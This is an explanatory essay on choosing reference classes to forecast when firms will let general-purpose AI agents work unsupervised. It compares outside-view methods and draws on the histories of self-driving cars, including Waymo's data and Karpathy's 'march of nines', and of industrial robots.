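# Choosing reference classes when forecasting the deployment of general-purpose AI agents

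## What is being forecast, and how reference classes work

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. An agent asked to close a company's monthly accounts might open the ledgers, write a small program to match payments to invoices, email a supplier about a gap, and choose its next step based on the reply. A general-purpose agent can take on many such jobs rather than just one. To predict when people will trust these agents to do long tasks unsupervised, forecasters often use a reference class, which is a set of past cases they consider similar enough to the present one for the outcomes to guide the forecast. Some use self-driving cars, industrial robots, earlier software automation, or technologies such as electricity that spread to most industries, while others extrapolate from the agents' own record.

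### Pinning the question down

The question can't be answered as it stands because it doesn't specify which tasks, how long they are, what share of users, or how much checking follows. Length is the easiest to define. The natural measure is the time a skilled person would need, so an agent may finish a "day-long task" in twenty minutes. Checking is harder to define because a manager who reads every line of an agent's report before acting on it is still supervising. A task is therefore unsupervised if no person watches or approves the steps and somebody uses the result without fully checking it. This definition allows someone to check one result in fifty, but not every result.

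With those terms fixed, one can write questions that a neutral judge could settle. Here are two:

- On what date will a company first sell an agent service that does software tasks of at least eight skilled human hours, unsupervised, for a paying customer?
- In what year will a representative survey of large US firms first find that agents do, unsupervised, at least half of the day-long computer tasks that suit them?

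One vendor and one tolerant customer would be enough to settle the first-sale question, if mistakes are easy to undo. The survey result also depends on auditors, insurers, purchasing departments and the firms that are slowest to change. A forecaster could consistently believe that the first sale has already happened and that the survey result is fifteen years away. Two people who argue about "when agents will be trusted" may therefore agree on the answers to both questions.

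Capability, deployment and wide use are distinct. An agent is capable of a task when it succeeds at a stated rate in tests. Deployment begins when someone lets it do the task for real, unsupervised. It is in wide use when it handles a large share of the cases it suits. An agent that gets nine in ten day-long tasks right looks very capable in tests, but a payroll manager who cannot tell which tasks it got wrong has good reason not to let it work unsupervised.

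A forecast that agents will be widely used needs to specify a denominator, such as all firms or all work. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting*, point out that a consumer counts as an adopter after buying a product once, while sales include repeat purchases. It is similarly easy to confuse how many firms have adopted agents with how much they use them. The share of firms that have ever run an agent unsupervised could reach 90% while agents do 2% of the work.

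### The outside view

The method goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the US defence research agency. They distinguished singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author's name are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, which leads to planning errors. For example, a building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each leave a 40% chance of at least one, and people are bad at estimating that combined chance by intuition.

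Kahneman and Tversky called reasoning from a project's details the "internal approach", which is now usually called the inside view. The outside view, their "external approach", starts from how long similar projects usually take instead of listing what could go wrong.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about the difference. Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He said about 40% had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also judged the present team slightly below average. The team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. This is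 one anecdote, from the man whose theory it supports. The expert's distribution included the teams that never finished, a detail that is easy to overlook.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a planning procedure, and the UK Department for Transport adopted it in 2004. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past, similar projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
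2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class from credible data.
3. Place the project at hand in the distribution.

The reference class for British road schemes contained 172 completed projects. Of these, 40% overran their budgets by 10% or less, and 80% by 32% or less. For a new motorway with an estimated cost of £100 million, planners would budget £115 million if they accept even odds of overrunning, £132 million if they accept a one-in-five risk, and £145 million, an uplift of 45%, if they accept only a one-in-ten risk. They don't have to predict what might go wrong with this particular motorway. They may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects.

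The arithmetic in reference class forecasting is easy. Finding good projects with valid data takes the most time and effort, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), and choosing the class "involves both art and science".

Kahneman and Tversky's original version leaves more room for what the forecaster knows about the case. She makes her own intuitive estimate, $x_0$, and then pulls it toward the class average, $\bar{x}$:

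$$\text{estimate} = \bar{x} + \rho\,(x_0 - \bar{x})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between such intuitions and what later happens. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that to a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the publisher had no predictive skill, $\rho$ would be 0 and his forecast should be the average, 4,000.

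The same logic applies to the width of the forecaster's interval. Under standard assumptions, it should be $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as wide as the interval for the class, so a correlation of $\rho = 0.4$ narrows it by only 8%. For AI agents, $\rho$ is hard to estimate because nobody has a long record of comparable forecasts. Forecasters should therefore stay near the class average and keep their intervals about as wide as the class's.

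### One case, many classes

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows which class to use. Flyvbjerg classes a guided bus on wheels as a road scheme and one on tracks as rail. To keep the risk of overrun to one in five, a scheme estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £132 million in the road class and £157 million in the rail class. A planner with a hybrid design could defend either budget. For IT system development, arguably the nearest category to AI agents, Flyvbjerg lists uplifts from 10% to 200%.

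Any single case belongs to many classes, and the classes give different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In a 2007 paper that is a standard modern treatment, Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide action, not only those that define probability as frequency. His remedy is to treat probability as always relative to some condition, so "the chance that this scheme overruns" is incomplete until one adds "given that it is a rail scheme". This clarifies what the number means, but a planner still has to decide which number to act on.

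Better statistics can only partly settle the choice of reference class. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A transport department with hundreds of schemes may benefit from such tools, but someone forecasting when firms will let AI agents work unsupervised has only one case. An accounting agent is a software product, a machine that acts without an operator, an office technology and a substitute for skilled labour, and each description gives the forecaster a different history to use.

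Kahneman and Tversky saw choosing a reference class as a trade-off. For a new book, the class of all hardcover novels has the best-measured distribution but may be too mixed to be informative. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but the new one may fall outside the range of those books. They thought that books on the same topic might be the best compromise. The trade-off is more severe for AI agents. The class of all technologies has many cases, but they have little in common. Earlier agents are the most similar to today's but have only a few years of history.

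The method's own advocates also warn that novelty makes it harder to apply. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that there is little or no relevant distributional data for predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found, and that it is hard to identify a class for predicting when a novel product will reach the market. Flyvbjerg claims the biggest advantage for projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology, such as a city's first metro line. He concedes that finding the right class gets harder with "new and unfamiliar technologies", and the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Both caveats apply to agents, so the record with roads and railways is weak evidence that the procedure will work here. Even in project planning, *Reference class forecasting*, a review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, finds open questions about the method's validity,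 applicability and limitations.

### How well forecasting by analogy has done

Forecasters of agents have few precedents and only loose similarities to work with, so in practice they do something closer to reasoning by analogy. Green and Armstrong (2007) tested this kind of reasoning in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. They asked experts to list past situations similar to a target, rate the similarity, and match each outcome to a possible outcome of the target. An administrator then derived the forecast, so the experts could not adjust it. The targets were decisions in eight conflicts. Experts who simply gave their opinion were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts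 collaborate did not improve accuracy.

That is a real gain from a procedure that takes little effort. But people who had two analogies and direct experience of one probably knew more to begin with, so the 60% partly reflects their knowledge of the field rather than the method. Even they were wrong two times in five. Predicting which decision the parties to a conflict will make is also a different task from predicting a date.

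A structured method does not prevent a slanted choice of cases. Green and Armstrong also applied the method to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, described the general approach as appealing but the execution as "disturbingly flawed". Anyone who looks for analogies to an alarm will find other alarms, so the wording of the target settles much of the forecast before the first similarity rating. Describing AI agents as a "hyped technology" or a "new kind of worker" would also slant the choice of cases, in opposite directions.

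Forecasts of new products' sales are closer to the present problem, because they concern timing. Many use the Bass model, which splits buyers into innovators, who buy unprompted, and imitators, who buy because others have:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = p\,(m - Y) + q\,\frac{Y}{m}\,(m - Y)$$

$Y$ is the number of adopters so far, $m$ the eventual total, and $p$ and $q$ the strengths of innovation and imitation. A product not yet on sale has no data to fit, so forecasters borrow $p$ and $q$ from earlier products. In one case, managers had to judge whether satellite television would spread like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. They chose cable, with promising results, but the test used only five observations.

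Goodwin and colleagues ran a much larger test, using a trade database of 97 electronic goods sold in the United States. They used 23 products that reached the market before 1995 as analogies to forecast sales of 21 later ones, from caller ID devices to smartphones, and compared the forecasts with 210 sales figures. Every method they tried tended to produce high percentage errors. Averaging the parameters of several analogies worked better than relying on the single most similar product, but using more than five or six analogies added little.

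The conditions were also fairly favorable, because the researchers had already discarded potential analogies whose sales the model could not sensibly fit, and every product belonged to one industry in one country. If camcorders and fax machines are a poor guide to DVD players, a forecast for AI agents that relies on electricity, or on any other single precedent, should have very wide error bars. The gain from averaging is some reason to use several classes at once, though how to weight and pool them is a separate problem. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014), a later review, concluded that no single method is likely to be accurate before launch. It also found that forecasters in this field rarely, if ever, give a probability distribution, which step 2 of Flyvbjerg's procedure is meant to supply.

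### The complaint about the label

Studies have given the outside view a good reputation, and people now apply the term to other methods. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed the uses he had encountered in conversations about AI. They included extending a trend line, deferring to expert surveys, blending several models by feel, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The evidence for the outside view comes from people who looked up how similar cases ended, and in his view it does not support the other practices. He recommended that people drop the phrase and name the method they are using. He also accepted a correction from Eliezer Yudkowsky that a reference class needs more cases than an analogy does, and cases that are more alike. By that standard, self-driving cars alone are an analogy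 for AI agents, not a reference class.

A reviewer on the forum LessWrong replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes giving up those words. The reviewer thought it was enough to pause and ask whether a more specific term would do. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another commenter defended the pair of terms as a way to distinguish looking at patterns from looking at mechanisms.

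In practice, both sides want nearly the same thing, which is for forecasters to state which reference class they used and why. The distinction between patterns and mechanisms still matters for agents, because trend extrapolation appears on both of Kokotajlo's lists. Extending the agents' own record is a kind of outside-view reasoning, but arguing for extending this trend rather than another is inside-view reasoning.

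### Three dates for each precedent

Kahneman and Tversky had a suggestion for classes whose members look too different to compare: change the quantity. The costs of two unrelated development projects may have nothing to do with each other, but the percentages by which they overran can go in one column. Something similar works for technologies. The calendar year in which factories took up electric motors has no bearing on AI agents, whereas the number of years between one milestone and the next might. Measuring those gaps takes three dates:

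- Demonstration is the first public showing.
- First unsupervised service is the first paid operation without a person watching.
- Wide use is use in a large share of the cases that the technology suits.

Forecasters estimate the date of first unsupervised service when they answer the question about a company's first sale of an agent service, and the date of wide use when they answer the survey question. A demonstration establishes some capability, but usually under conditions the demonstrator chose, so the gap between demonstration and deployment depends partly on how favorable those conditions were.

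Goodwin and colleagues note in their 2013 study that a recent product may match current conditions but has a short history, while an old one has a full history that may no longer apply. Self-driving cars are an example of the first problem, and electricity is an example of the second. Some precedents will lack a date because the technology has not reached wide use. They still belong in the class, just as the curriculum teams that gave up belonged in the expert's answer. A forecaster who leaves them out will expect wide use of agents too soon.

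## The case for self-driving cars as the reference class

Forecasters who use self-driving cars as the reference class see them as the same kind of machine as AI agents. Both learn much of their behaviour from data, act in a world that nobody can fully describe in advance, and have to get a long series of small decisions right. Self-driving cars looked nearly finished in demonstrations many years before they could operate without a human driver. If agents follow the same path, a demonstration in which one closes a company's accounts without help is weak evidence that finance departments will soon let agents do this unsupervised.

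### Karpathy's argument

The best-known version of this case comes from Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He discussed agents with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). People in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate. By an agent he meant something a firm would use in place of an employee or an intern. He thought the agents of that time couldn't fill that role because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well, and didn't remember what people told them.

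His intuitions about timing came from self-driving cars. Around 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project took him for a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. He thought the product was very close. He now believes that some tasks have a large gap between demo and product, especially those where failure has serious consequences.

Karpathy describes closing that gap as a "march of nines". Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a demo that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He argues that each nine takes the same amount of work, even though it removes fewer failures than the one before. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures per hundred attempts, while going from 99% to 99.9% removes fewer than one. He roughly recalls that the team at Tesla got through two or three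 nines in about five years, with more still to go.

If effort stays constant, his rule implies a simple formula for the wait:

$$T = \tau \,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{f_0}{f_1}\right)$$

Here $f_0$ is the failure rate at the demonstration, $f_1$ is the rate the job can tolerate, and $\tau$ is the number of years needed to add each nine of reliability. By Karpathy's recollection, $\tau$ is between 1.7 and 2.5 years. Going from 90% to 99.9% would then take 3.3 to 5 years, and reaching 99.999% would take 6.7 to 10. Whether each nine takes the same time depends on how fast developers can find and remove rare failures.

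The nines explain why Karpathy expects a delay, but he estimated its length by intuition. When Patel asked why he chose ten years rather than one or fifty, he cited about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He said the problems seemed tractable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me".

One objection to the analogy with driving is that people can undo many of an agent's mistakes, by restoring a file or rejecting a change, but nobody can undo a crash. Karpathy accepts this for casual programming, but not for production software, where one error can leak the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that a coding agent working without pause could fail often even with a very low error rate per task. He put the human error rate at one mistake per 400,000 miles, or about seven years of driving, and the agent would get through the equivalent of those seven years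 much sooner. The analogy therefore fits tasks where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as sending a payment, better than tasks such as drafting a report that a colleague will revise.

Patel also suggested that much of the time spent developing self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which agents now get from the language models they run on. Moving an agent into a new line of work might then be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models provide so much, because they still make mistakes and have gaps. But he granted that software is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. This matters a lot for how fast agents could spread once they work, but less for how soon they will work.

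### From the first demonstrations to an empty driver's seat

Karpathy dates the start of self-driving to 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads. In 1995 a Mercedes equipped by Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich drove more than 1,600 kilometres between Bavaria and Denmark, with the computer in control for about 95% of the way. The same year, a Carnegie Mellon minivan crossed the United States. Its computer steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles, while researchers worked the pedals. Measured by distance, that is close to two nines (99%) for steering. The public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 25 years later.

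DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a series of races for self-driving vehicles. In 2004 no vehicle got further than eight miles along a 142-mile desert course. A year and a half later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed an urban course with traffic. Google began its own project in 2009. By the time it announced the project in October 2010, its cars had driven 140,000 miles with safety drivers ready to take over. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google car.

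Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, an Alphabet company, which started a commercial service in the Phoenix suburbs in December 2018. Most of its cars still had a safety driver. A taxi with a safety driver costs at least as much to run as an ordinary taxi, so Waymo had little worth selling until it could remove the driver. One of the better objections to the analogy is that an AI agent can be worth paying for even when a person supervises it, and the revenue can fund improvements. But Tesla sold supervised driver assistance to a great many owners for years, and that income did not quickly lead to driverless cars.

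The best date for the first unsupervised service is October 2020, when Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area. The gap between demonstration and service depends heavily on which demonstration is used. Waymo's service came 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck, 25 after the long drives of 1995, ten after Google's announcement and about six after Karpathy's ride. The last two are fairer comparisons for today's agents, since those cars were already doing the eventual job on public roads. Waymo also removed the driver only within a narrow operating domain (the set of conditions in which a system is permitted or designed to work), which was initially a group of sunny suburbs with wide streets.

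There is no date yet for the wide use of self-driving cars. Karpathy would count it as reached when people no longer need a driving licence, and he told Patel that the end was "not near".

### Slow progress, then fast growth

Some people read this history more optimistically, because the long wait ended in rapid expansion. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the number in 2024 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas. In July it was about to remove human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). By early September three of the four had opened to riders, which brought the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In mid-October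 Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride. By the end of that month Waymo operated in 15 cities, and the latest ones had taken months of work, compared with a decade for the first.

Ridership has grown more slowly than the service area. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports more than half a million rides a week in November. That is about a quarter more than in February, after a year in which volume more than tripled. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the monthly figures for California, which are also mixed. September's 1,528,823 driverless rides were a record and 50% above the previous September, but the weekly rate was only about 8% above April's peak. Over the third quarter as a whole, rides fell 3% while miles rose 18%, and 47.9% of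 the miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

Part of the summer dip coincided with a safety problem that has since returned. In May Waymo stopped offering driverless freeway rides after its cars had trouble with construction zones. It made corrections and resumed the rides in late July. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had entered an active construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Construction zones are part of what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. Waymo knew about this problem and had tried to fix it, but it recurred six years after the first driverless service began.

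Permits and hardware explain some of Waymo's pace. Waymo needed state approval for Sacramento, San Diego and larger areas around Los Angeles and San Francisco, and received it in August, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*. It also has to buy and equip every car. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet by city, which add up to at least 3,600 vehicles, about twice an outside estimate from August 2025. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. An AI company can start another copy of an agent on a server, and most office work needs no permit. That is a good reason to expect agents to spread faster than robotaxis once firms trust them, but it doesn't make them trustworthy sooner. In California, cars may no longer be scarce, since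 one of Hubbard's possible explanations for the empty miles is that the fleet has outgrown demand.

### The staff out of sight

Karpathy's most difficult point for optimists is that people still help the cars remotely. He said developers haven't removed the person but have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) takes the same view in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and refuses to call such services driverless. He wrote that cars were believed to need human intervention every few miles.

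According to California's figures, remote staff helped Waymo's cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one stop every 200 miles, much rarer than Brooks suggested, although the count may miss help that staff gave while a car kept moving. There were about four such stops per 100 rides, so at least 96 rides in 100 had none. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

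A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. A firm that runs thousands of copies of one agent could have the same trouble if a change to a bank's website caused all of them to request help in the same hour, so it would need more staff than an average day requires.

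Remote help also complicates the October 2020 date. A ride with even one request for confirmation is not strictly unsupervised, though most rides have none. Forecasters need to specify whether an agent that occasionally asks a human a question counts as supervised.

### How long a nine took

California's disengagement reports also provide a rough check on Karpathy's recollection. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report each time the safety driver took over or the system handed back control. Google's first report, for the period to November 2015, works out to about 1,200 miles per disengagement. Waymo's figure rose to about 5,100 in 2016, 13,200 in 2019 and 30,000 in 2020. It dropped to about 8,000 in 2021 and was roughly 10,000 in 2024, according to a commenter in calvinfo's forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*.

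Dividing the years by the number of tenfold improvements gives an estimate of $\tau$, but the answer depends on where the series stops:

| Period | Improvement in miles per disengagement | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | about 4 times | 1.6 |
| 2015 to 2019 | about 11 times | 3.9 |
| 2015 to 2020 | about 24 times | 3.6 |
| 2015 to 2024 | about 8 times | 10 |

Nobody who follows the industry thinks Waymo's cars were worse in 2024 than in 2020. The reports cover testing but not the commercial driverless service, so Waymo's test miles shifted toward harder places as it mastered easier ones. Companies also decide which takeovers they have to report, and a cautious safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. The same forum commenter gives 28,000 miles per disengagement in 2024 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which is nearly three times Waymo's figure even though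 Zoox's service is tiny. About four years per nine is a reasonable estimate for the period before 2021, but the data don't rule out Karpathy's two years or a much slower pace.

Another problem with counting nines is that the result depends on what counts as a failure. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars needed remote help about every 200 miles and had a collision, counting any contact however slight, about every 167,000 miles. These two failure rates, for the same fleet in the same months, differ by almost three nines. Waymo also reports that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. An AI agent's failures also range in severity, from a clumsy sentence to a deleted database, so "three nines" means little unless the forecaster specifies which failures are counted.

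### Forecasts and what happened

The most prominent forecasts came from people with a commercial interest in selling cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeatedly promised full autonomy within a year or two, and several carmakers announced target years around 2020. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts by major executives, as they stood in 2017. The target dates for 18 of them have passed, and by his scoring none of those 18 has come true.

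Two forecasters with less at stake also recorded predictions with specific dates. Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and scores them every year. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds in early 2016 that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets because everyone disagreed with him.

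| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by then |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; about 30 cars in Austin in 2025, with an employee aboard |
| Ford, 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in ride services by 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
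| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise sold driverless rides from 2022; GM shut the service in 2024 |
| Christiano, 2016 | 60% chance of ten US cities by July 2023 | Only Phoenix clearly qualified |
| Christiano, 2023 | Even odds on ten of the 50 largest US cities by about January 2026 | Between February and September 2026, on a generous count |
| Brooks, 2018 | Taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major city no earlier than 2032 | A service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
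| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | 15 cities in October 2026 |

Self-driving cars reached ten cities, the threshold in Christiano's bets, roughly ten years after the first bet instead of seven. In his 2023 review, he thought the evidence available in 2016 had justified a 30–40% probability of meeting the deadline. He also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, since the timing had depended on so many events that could have gone differently, including the pandemic. The width of that range is at least as useful to anyone forecasting agents as the fact that he lost the bets.

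He also disputes the popular story that everybody was wildly optimistic. Most of the experts and tech people he consulted in 2016 thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. The optimism was in company valuations, headlines and Musk's statements. One lesson is that outsiders should have listened to the engineers. The trouble with applying this lesson to AI is that AI insiders tend to be optimistic. In 2023 Christiano gave about a 30% chance that, by July 2033, AI would match the economic impact of cheap simulations of human experts, and the researchers he most respected thought that was too low.

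Brooks's record also needs some care, because a "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if something happens too soon, which makes it a safe bet on any technology that might never arrive. He concedes that Waymo appears to have beaten his 2032 prediction by eight years, but he doesn't count it as a miss because remote staff help the cars. The commenter in calvinfo's thread called this sort of scoring heavy-handed rules lawyering, and to a passenger the prediction was still eight years off. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that to beat his 50-city prediction, Waymo would have to double its number of cities that year and then quintuple it in 2027. Waymo had tripled the number by October, so it now needs to more than triple it again. Brooks is still likely to be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

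Christiano concluded from his losses that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than academic benchmarks suggest, which supports Karpathy. But he rejected the inference that reliability will hold back AI everywhere, because he thought it put too much weight on a single example. Driving is unusual even among human jobs, because most of it is easy and the rare dangerous moments matter most. A software engineer doesn't have to make a long sequence of snap judgements, and can write tests and reread the code before anyone uses it. A commenter on his post added that a car's neural network has to fit on a chip in the vehicle, with a limited power supply, while language models run in data centres and have had far more room to grow.

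These differences all favour agents. They are strongest for work that an agent can check before handing it over, such as code with a good set of tests, and weaker for negotiating with a supplier or moving money, where the first attempt may be final.

### What the class predicts for agents

A forecast needs a starting date, so suppose that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which Karpathy called "extremely impressive" in October 2025, were at the stage Google's cars had reached in 2010 to 2014. Cars took another six to ten years to reach their first unsupervised service. The same gap would put the first paid, unsupervised agents between 2031 and 2035, and Karpathy's decade also ends in 2035. Driverless cars still weren't in wide use six years after the first service, so the reference class implies no wide use of agents before 2037.

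Those dates are for tasks in which a mistake is about as serious as a crash. Tasks where more failures are acceptable need fewer nines of reliability, and each nine fewer makes the date earlier by 1.7 years at Karpathy's fastest pace, or by about four years at the rate in the earlier California reports. If bookkeeping needs three nines and driving needs five, this reference class would put unsupervised bookkeeping roughly three to eight years earlier than the dates above. At the fast end of the range, that is before 2030.

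The history of self-driving cars also suggests that firms would first let agents work on their own at a narrow set of jobs under favourable conditions, then add jobs one at a time, with people on call whom the customer never sees. A bad incident could set a vendor back or put it out of business. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, closed the robotaxi business the next year.

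Self-driving as a whole is only one case, but its development programmes, counted separately, form a small reference class, at least for the United States. Waymo reached a large paid service, Cruise reached a paid service and then closed, and Argo AI closed without reaching one. At the start of 2026, Zoox was giving free rides in parts of two cities, and Tesla still had an employee in the car with paying passengers. The date when an unsupervised agent is first sold depends only on the fastest vendor, so a forecast of that date should use Waymo's timeline. A firm forecasting when its own supplier's agent will be ready should use all five programmes, only one of which has succeeded at scale.

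## The case for industrial robots

Industrial robots worked unsupervised decades before self-driving cars did, though they were far less intelligent. A car has to deal with whatever turns up on the road, but a factory owner can change the factory to suit the robot by holding every part in the same position, fencing people out and running one product on the line for months. Forecasters who use robots as the reference class expect firms to trust AI agents first with work that has been rearranged to suit them, and expect use to spread as the rearranging gets cheaper. Waymo did a milder version of this by choosing easy suburbs, though it didn't rebuild them.

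### From one arm to five million

Unimation, a Connecticut company, built the first industrial robot, the Unimate. General Motors put one on an assembly line in 1961, according to IndustryWeek's *That Was Then* (2017). It lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine by repeating a stored sequence of movements, and it couldn't see what it was picking up. Unimation's founder, Joseph Engelberger, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991) that his pioneer robot ran for 100,000 hours (more than 11 years of continuous work) at General Motors.

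Unimation had a prototype in about 1959 and a robot in unsupervised service in 1961, roughly two years later. Waymo took ten years, counted from Google's announcement. The 1961 date relies on a loose definition of "unsupervised", because people worked nearby and could step in. A stricter definition gives January 1981, when the Japanese company FANUC opened a robot factory that ran whole shifts with nobody there.

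The world outside Communist countries had about 50,000 robots in 1982, according to the US trade commission, USITC. The *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* put the world's stock at 720,000 at the end of 1998. It reached 5 million in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. Growth averaged about 18% a year from 1982 to 1998 and 7% from 1998 to 2025, although the three counts may define a robot slightly differently. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029.

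The date when robots came into wide use depends on what one counts. *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1988) reports data from 100 major US firms in ten industries. On average, half of an industry's major potential users had begun using robots 12 years after the first firm did. In Japan this took about eight years. In Mansfield's model, Japan's later start accounted for the whole difference, because it let Japanese firms learn from others. For numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, reaching half of the major potential users took about five years.

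Adoption looks slower than those five years suggest when one counts machines instead of firms. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, found that only 3 to 4% of US metal-cutting machine tools were numerically controlled after 25 years on the market. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Mansfield's covers major firms and Hunt and Hunt's covers every workshop. Still, a forecaster who heard that half the big manufacturers had adopted the technology would have badly overestimated how much metal cutting was done with it.

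### Running with the lights off

FANUC is the usual example of a company whose factories run unattended for weeks. RCR Wireless traces the claim to a 2003 CNN article, which reported that FANUC's robots can go unsupervised for as long as 30 days. FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* makes the more modest claim that unmanned machining runs "for long hours, including nights and weekends", while workers help robots assemble the heavy parts of several products.

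Other accounts fit the modest version. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the 1981 factory ran one or two of its three shifts with no one present. The factory lost money and FANUC shut it, then revived the idea in a new plant in 1998. In 2002 the company announced a robot cell that could machine parts unattended for 72 hours. "Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future", a McKinsey article by Tilley, describes a FANUC plant where four workers per shift supervise robots that build robots. There is good evidence that machining can run unattended over a weekend, but little that a whole factory can do so for a month.

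FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how a plant that opened in 2018 runs unattended over a weekend. In each cell, a camera finds the part, a gripper adjusts to its size, and a robot places it in a jig that holds it in exactly the right position for cutting. If the camera fails to find the part, the cell tries again instead of stopping, because even a small stoppage could require someone to come in on a Sunday. FANUC still finds visual inspection and the inspection of screws difficult to automate, more so than the machining itself.

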